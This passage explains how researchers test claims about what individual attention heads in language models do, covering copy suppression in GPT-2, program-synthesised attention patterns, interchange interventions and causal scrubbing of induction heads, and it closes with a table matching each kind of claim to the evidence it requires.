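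To see whether the rule fitted ordinary text, they looked at the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which account for about half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if the predicted token was among the model's ten most likely at that stage, among the two that the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. About 80% of the sampled cases met all three conditions, but this figure may not hold for predictions that the head improved less.

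The weights fit the rule well. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten tokens whose logits are lowered most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". To test the attention rule, the researchers used each token's unembedding vector as a query, representing a model about to predict that token, and each token's embedding after the first MLP layer as a key. For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own.

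GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so that result could also arise if the head merely matched similar vectors, as a duplicate-token head does. The researchers therefore repeated the test with embeddings taken after the first MLP layer on both sides. The match was much weaker, so the head responds to a token that the model is predicting rather than one it is processing as input.

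### How much of the head survives?

The next test removed everything the head does except what the stated rule describes. For the attention half, McDougall and colleagues kept the head's contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model rated most likely to come next, and replaced the others with averages. For the output half, they kept only the part of each contribution that lies along the attended token's unembedding vector, and only if it lowered that token's score.

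They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, and compared this with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{rule only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

With both filters applied, the head preserved 76.9% of its effect on the predictions. For example, if removing the head moved the predictions by 0.100 on average, filtering it would leave a gap of about 0.023. The attention filter alone preserved 95.2% and the output filter alone preserved 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from the output filter. In the 1% of predictions where removing the head made the most difference, the two filters together preserved 88.1%.

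One problem with the output rule is that the head also suppresses related words. In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token ranked second to tenth among the most suppressed tokens. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". A rule about related words would probably describe the head better than one about exact copies.

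The 95.2% for attention reflects only which tokens the head attends to, not how strongly, because the filter selects the tokens the head may draw on but then uses the head's real attention weights on them. The researchers say they don't explain precisely when, or how much, the head suppresses a token.

In a stricter experiment, the researchers tried to calculate the attention itself. For each earlier token, they used only the part of the residual stream that points along that token's unembedding vector. This preserved 25% of the head's effect, even though they left the output half of the head unchanged. They then also counted related words and fitted a scaling factor and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, which raised the figure to 61% on separate test data. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the head attended most to a capitalised word, so they suspect that the calculation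 misses cases of copy suppression involving names, rather than some unrelated behaviour.

Copy suppression is therefore a well-supported rule across general web text for what head 10.7 suppresses and where it attends to do so, though it is much less complete as an account of how strongly the head acts. The label is still a large improvement on "negative name mover", which described the head's effect on one kind of sentence.

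### Programs in place of attention patterns

One could also replace a head's attention with a pattern calculated from the text alone. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) automated this by showing Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of where a head attends and asking it to write a Python program that produces the same pattern. Doing this for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

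They scored each program by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Here $A$ is the real pattern and $\hat{A}$ is the program's. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all the weight on the first. The numerator is 0.7, the denominator is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, and the score is 0.54, although 70% of the attention is in the right place. The best programs averaged 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, all on simple short stories.

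Hayes and colleagues then replaced attention patterns in the models with programs, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. The heads kept their own value and output weights, so the experiment tests only the part of an operator claim that concerns attention. When the patterns of a quarter of the heads were replaced, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by as little as 16% on average.

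The strength of that result depends on how it compares with other ways of replacing the heads. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so the choice of program matters. Setting the heads' outputs to zero was a tougher comparison. In GPT-2 and the Llama model, the programs always did better than zeros, but in TinyLlama there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

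Hayes and colleagues think the first heads they replaced are mostly ones that attend to a sink and contribute little. A short program can imitate such a head almost perfectly, but deleting the head also changes little. GPT-2 scored about the same on multiple-choice tests whether heads were replaced with programs or deleted, until roughly half of them were affected. A replacement therefore supports treating a head's role as an operator only if it does clearly better than removing the head.

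### Interchange interventions

A rule may give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Geiger and colleagues compare a network with an algorithm by intervening on the intermediate steps of both. In an *interchange intervention*, you run the model on a "base" input but set some internal part to the value it has on a different "source" input. Then you make the corresponding change in the algorithm and check whether the outputs agree. For a single change like this, the operation on the model is the same as patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose treating the two terms as synonyms. But their comparison also requires the algorithm to predict the result.

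One example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks the first pair, then the second, and compares the two results.

| Input | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle, triangle, square | Yes | No | False |
| Source: square, triangle, triangle, triangle | No | Yes | False |
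| Base, with the first result from the source | No | No | True |

Both inputs give "false", but the algorithm predicts "true" for the mixture. If a network has neurons that hold the result for the first pair, moving their values from source to base should also change its answer to "true". There would be no reason to expect this change if the network had only memorised the answers.

You could test an induction head the same way. Suppose the base is E F G H E and the source is A B C D C. A head that follows the induction rule attends to position 2 in the base and raises the logit of F, and attends to position 4 in the source and raises the logit of D. You would then run the base with the attention pattern from the source. If the head follows the rule, it should raise H, the fourth token of the base, which is not the answer to either sequence. You would need to measure the head's own effect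 on the logits, because other induction heads would still promote F.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithful an algorithm is to a network. Like copy scores, it is easier to interpret alongside the score of a bad explanation. With three possible shapes, the right answer in the pairs task is "true" five ninths of the time, so an algorithm that always answers "true" would reach 56%.

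The result also depends on an *alignment*, a mapping from steps of the algorithm to parts of the network. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls an algorithm a faithful interpretation only relative to a particular alignment. For a head, researchers must decide before the test whether a step such as "find the earlier match" corresponds to the head's attention pattern, its queries or something an earlier head wrote. If the test fails, the algorithm could be wrong, or it could be right but matched to the wrong part of the network.

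Geiger and colleagues could test every combination in their small example because it has only 81 inputs and they had built the network by hand to follow the algorithm. Nobody can test every combination in a language model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that work on large networks can aim only for approximate agreement between network and algorithm.

### Testing the textbook account of induction

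Causal scrubbing, which Geiger and colleagues include in the same framework, replaces many activations at once. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* starts from the idea that a hypothesis about a model implies which activations should not matter. For example, if a head's queries depend only on the current token, everything else that feeds into them can come from an unrelated text without changing the model's behaviour.

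In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's researchers applied this to a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 do induction, and head 0.0 usually attends to the previous token. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs came from a different text. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this gap of 0.053 it recovered:

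$$\text{recovered} = \frac{0.213 - \text{loss under the hypothesis}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The textbook account makes three claims about the induction heads. Their queries come only from the current token's embedding, their keys only from the previous-token head, which always looks one place back, and their values only from the embedding of the attended token. The researchers tested these claims separately and together, then revised the account several times:

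| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average influence of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Run four first-layer heads without any restriction | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Go back to step 2, but simplify three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
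| 5. Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers had not expected much more, and some of the people who wrote the induction-heads paper also came close when asked to guess the figure.

The first revision accounts for the fact that first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token. This changes each token's vector in a predictable way, and an induction head can learn to rely on the changed version. The second revision allows for longer matches. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so when the name appears again, the head can match both "D" and "urs" before finding "ley".

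The third revision concerns heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which attend to other copies of the current token. For example, head 0.2 attends from "Democratic" to every earlier "Democratic". Replacing these heads' attention with its average destroys this behaviour, so the researchers let them run normally, along with the previous-token head. This gave the best result, 91%, but partly because the hypothesis no longer constrained what those four heads do.

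The researchers noticed that attending to another copy of a first-layer token moves the same information as attending to the token itself, so their fourth hypothesis treated the three heads as if they always attended to the current token. This lowered the figure to 86%, but the hypothesis is more specific. The last hypothesis lists exceptions to the previous-token head's usual behavior. In "I've", the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". Other exceptions occur around "a", "an", "to" and full stops.

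At every step, the combined figure is close to the product of the other three. For the textbook account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. If this pattern holds more widely, a rule with three parts that each recover 90% would recover only about 73% when combined, so testing the parts separately can make an explanation look better than it is.

The scores cover only contexts that end in tokens for which induction helps more on average than common word pairs. The researchers recover less of the loss when they include every token, and they suspect these heads do other things besides induction. Induction is one of the best-known mechanisms in the field and the model has only 16 heads, but after five revisions the researchers still don't describe the result as fully specific or fully understandable.

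### More than one rule can pass

More than one rule can pass the same test. Before the sweep, the examples fit both "links the tokens of any year from 1000 to 1999" and "links the tokens of any year from 1000 to 1986".

Hayes and colleagues had a program synthesised for each head, but when they searched the whole collection, a program written for a different head fitted better for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. Choosing the best of many programs will always produce some matches by chance, and many heads attend mainly to the first token, so a program written for one will suit the others. In either case, a close fit is weak evidence that a program is the right description of that particular head.

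Head 10.7 could also be called a "calibration head", because removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether it formed to reduce overconfidence or to suppress careless copying. The two descriptions imply different behavior on some inputs. A head that corrected overconfidence in general should also lower a very confident prediction of a word that has not appeared in the text, but a copy-suppression head would have no earlier occurrence of that word to attend to.

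The same problem affects whole circuits. The 75 Pythia circuits, for example, shared few connections but were largely interchangeable. *ScrubID identifiability aware auditing for mechanistic interpretability* proposes reporting how much equally faithful circuits disagree, how stable they are when the search is repeated, and whether they contradict one another about which components are necessary. The measures were checked against known answers on synthetic examples, so it's too early to rely on their exact form. Reporting the disagreement would still be better than publishing only the first circuit the search found.

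When two rules pass the same tests, the useful next step is to look for an input or intervention that makes their predictions differ. If nobody can find one, the choice between the rules may not matter for the range of inputs considered.

### What an average can hide

The 76.9% for copy suppression is an average over predictions, and other ways of averaging give different figures. With the model's loss in place of KL divergence, the rule recovered 82% of the head's net effect but only 45% of its absolute effect.

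For example, suppose that removing a head raises the loss by 3 on one token and lowers it by 2 on another, for a net effect of 1 and an absolute effect of 5. Replacing the head with a substitute raises the loss by 1.0 on the first token and lowers it by 0.9 on the second. The substitute's net error is 0.1, so it recovers 90% of the net effect, but its absolute error is 1.9, so it recovers only 62% of the absolute effect. Head 10.7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, so there is plenty of room for a substitute's errors to cancel.

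A percentage can also mislead when its baseline isn't zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same kinds of filter to other heads in the last three layers, many kept more than half of their effect, though none kept as much as head 10.7. Its 76.9% is therefore less impressive than it would be if an unrelated head scored zero.

An average can hide rare failures. If a head matters equally on every input and a rule fails completely on 1% of them, the rule still recovers 99% of the effect. Geiger and colleagues point out that one can use the largest error instead of the average, and that some inputs might require a perfectly faithful explanation for safety reasons while others matter less. If someone intends to rely on a head's role, I would want to see the worst cases in the stated range as well as the average.

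### When the rule is as long as the head

Multiplying by the head's own weights is a rule that always passes every test, but it explains nothing. Geiger and colleagues start from this problem, since in one sense we already know every causal fact about a network. The share a rule recovers is therefore informative only if we also know how simple the rule is.

The stricter attention rule for head 10.7 has about as many fitted numbers as the head's query and key weights. It fits a scaling factor and an offset for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, which makes about 100,000 numbers, while the weights contain 2 × 768 × 64, or 98,304. The rule is easier to interpret than the weights because each number belongs to a particular token, but it preserved only 61% of the head's effect.

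Some heads may have no short rule. A head's attention score can depend on as many independent pairs of directions as the head has dimensions, often 64 or 128. Luger and colleagues think perhaps most attention behaviours need only two to six pairs, which people could probably understand one by one. They think some behaviours may need nearly all the pairs, and give the answer-selection head as a possible example. It seems to have a single behaviour, but they are still far from describing it completely.

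Such a head may still have a role. One could show that it attends to relevant content, or that a later component depends on it, without having a rule that could replace the head.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

An operator claim needs much of the same evidence as the other three claims, plus a rule written down before the test. For each kind of claim, the last column gives a result that should make you withdraw or narrow it.

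| Claim | Evidence it requires | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern: the head attends to positions of a stated kind | Attention scores on the kind of text the label covers, compared with random attention and with a fixed offset | The head usually attends elsewhere on that text, or a fixed offset does equally well |
| Effect: its output raises or lowers the scores of stated tokens | The head's contribution to the logits on that text, compared with other heads | The stated tokens' scores don't change, or all tokens' scores change equally |
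| Circuit role: it supplies stated information to later components in a task | Path patching into a named receiver with matched prompts, plus random heads from the same layers and a comparison task | Cutting the connection leaves the receiver unchanged, or other information has the same effect |
| Operator: a stated rule predicts the head and can replace it on a stated range of inputs | Correct predictions on new inputs, including the edges of the range; agreement with the weights; a replacement that does better than removal and than a wrong rule; interchange interventions; average and worst-case results | An important group of inputs within the range on which the rule and the head disagree, or a rule no simpler than the head |
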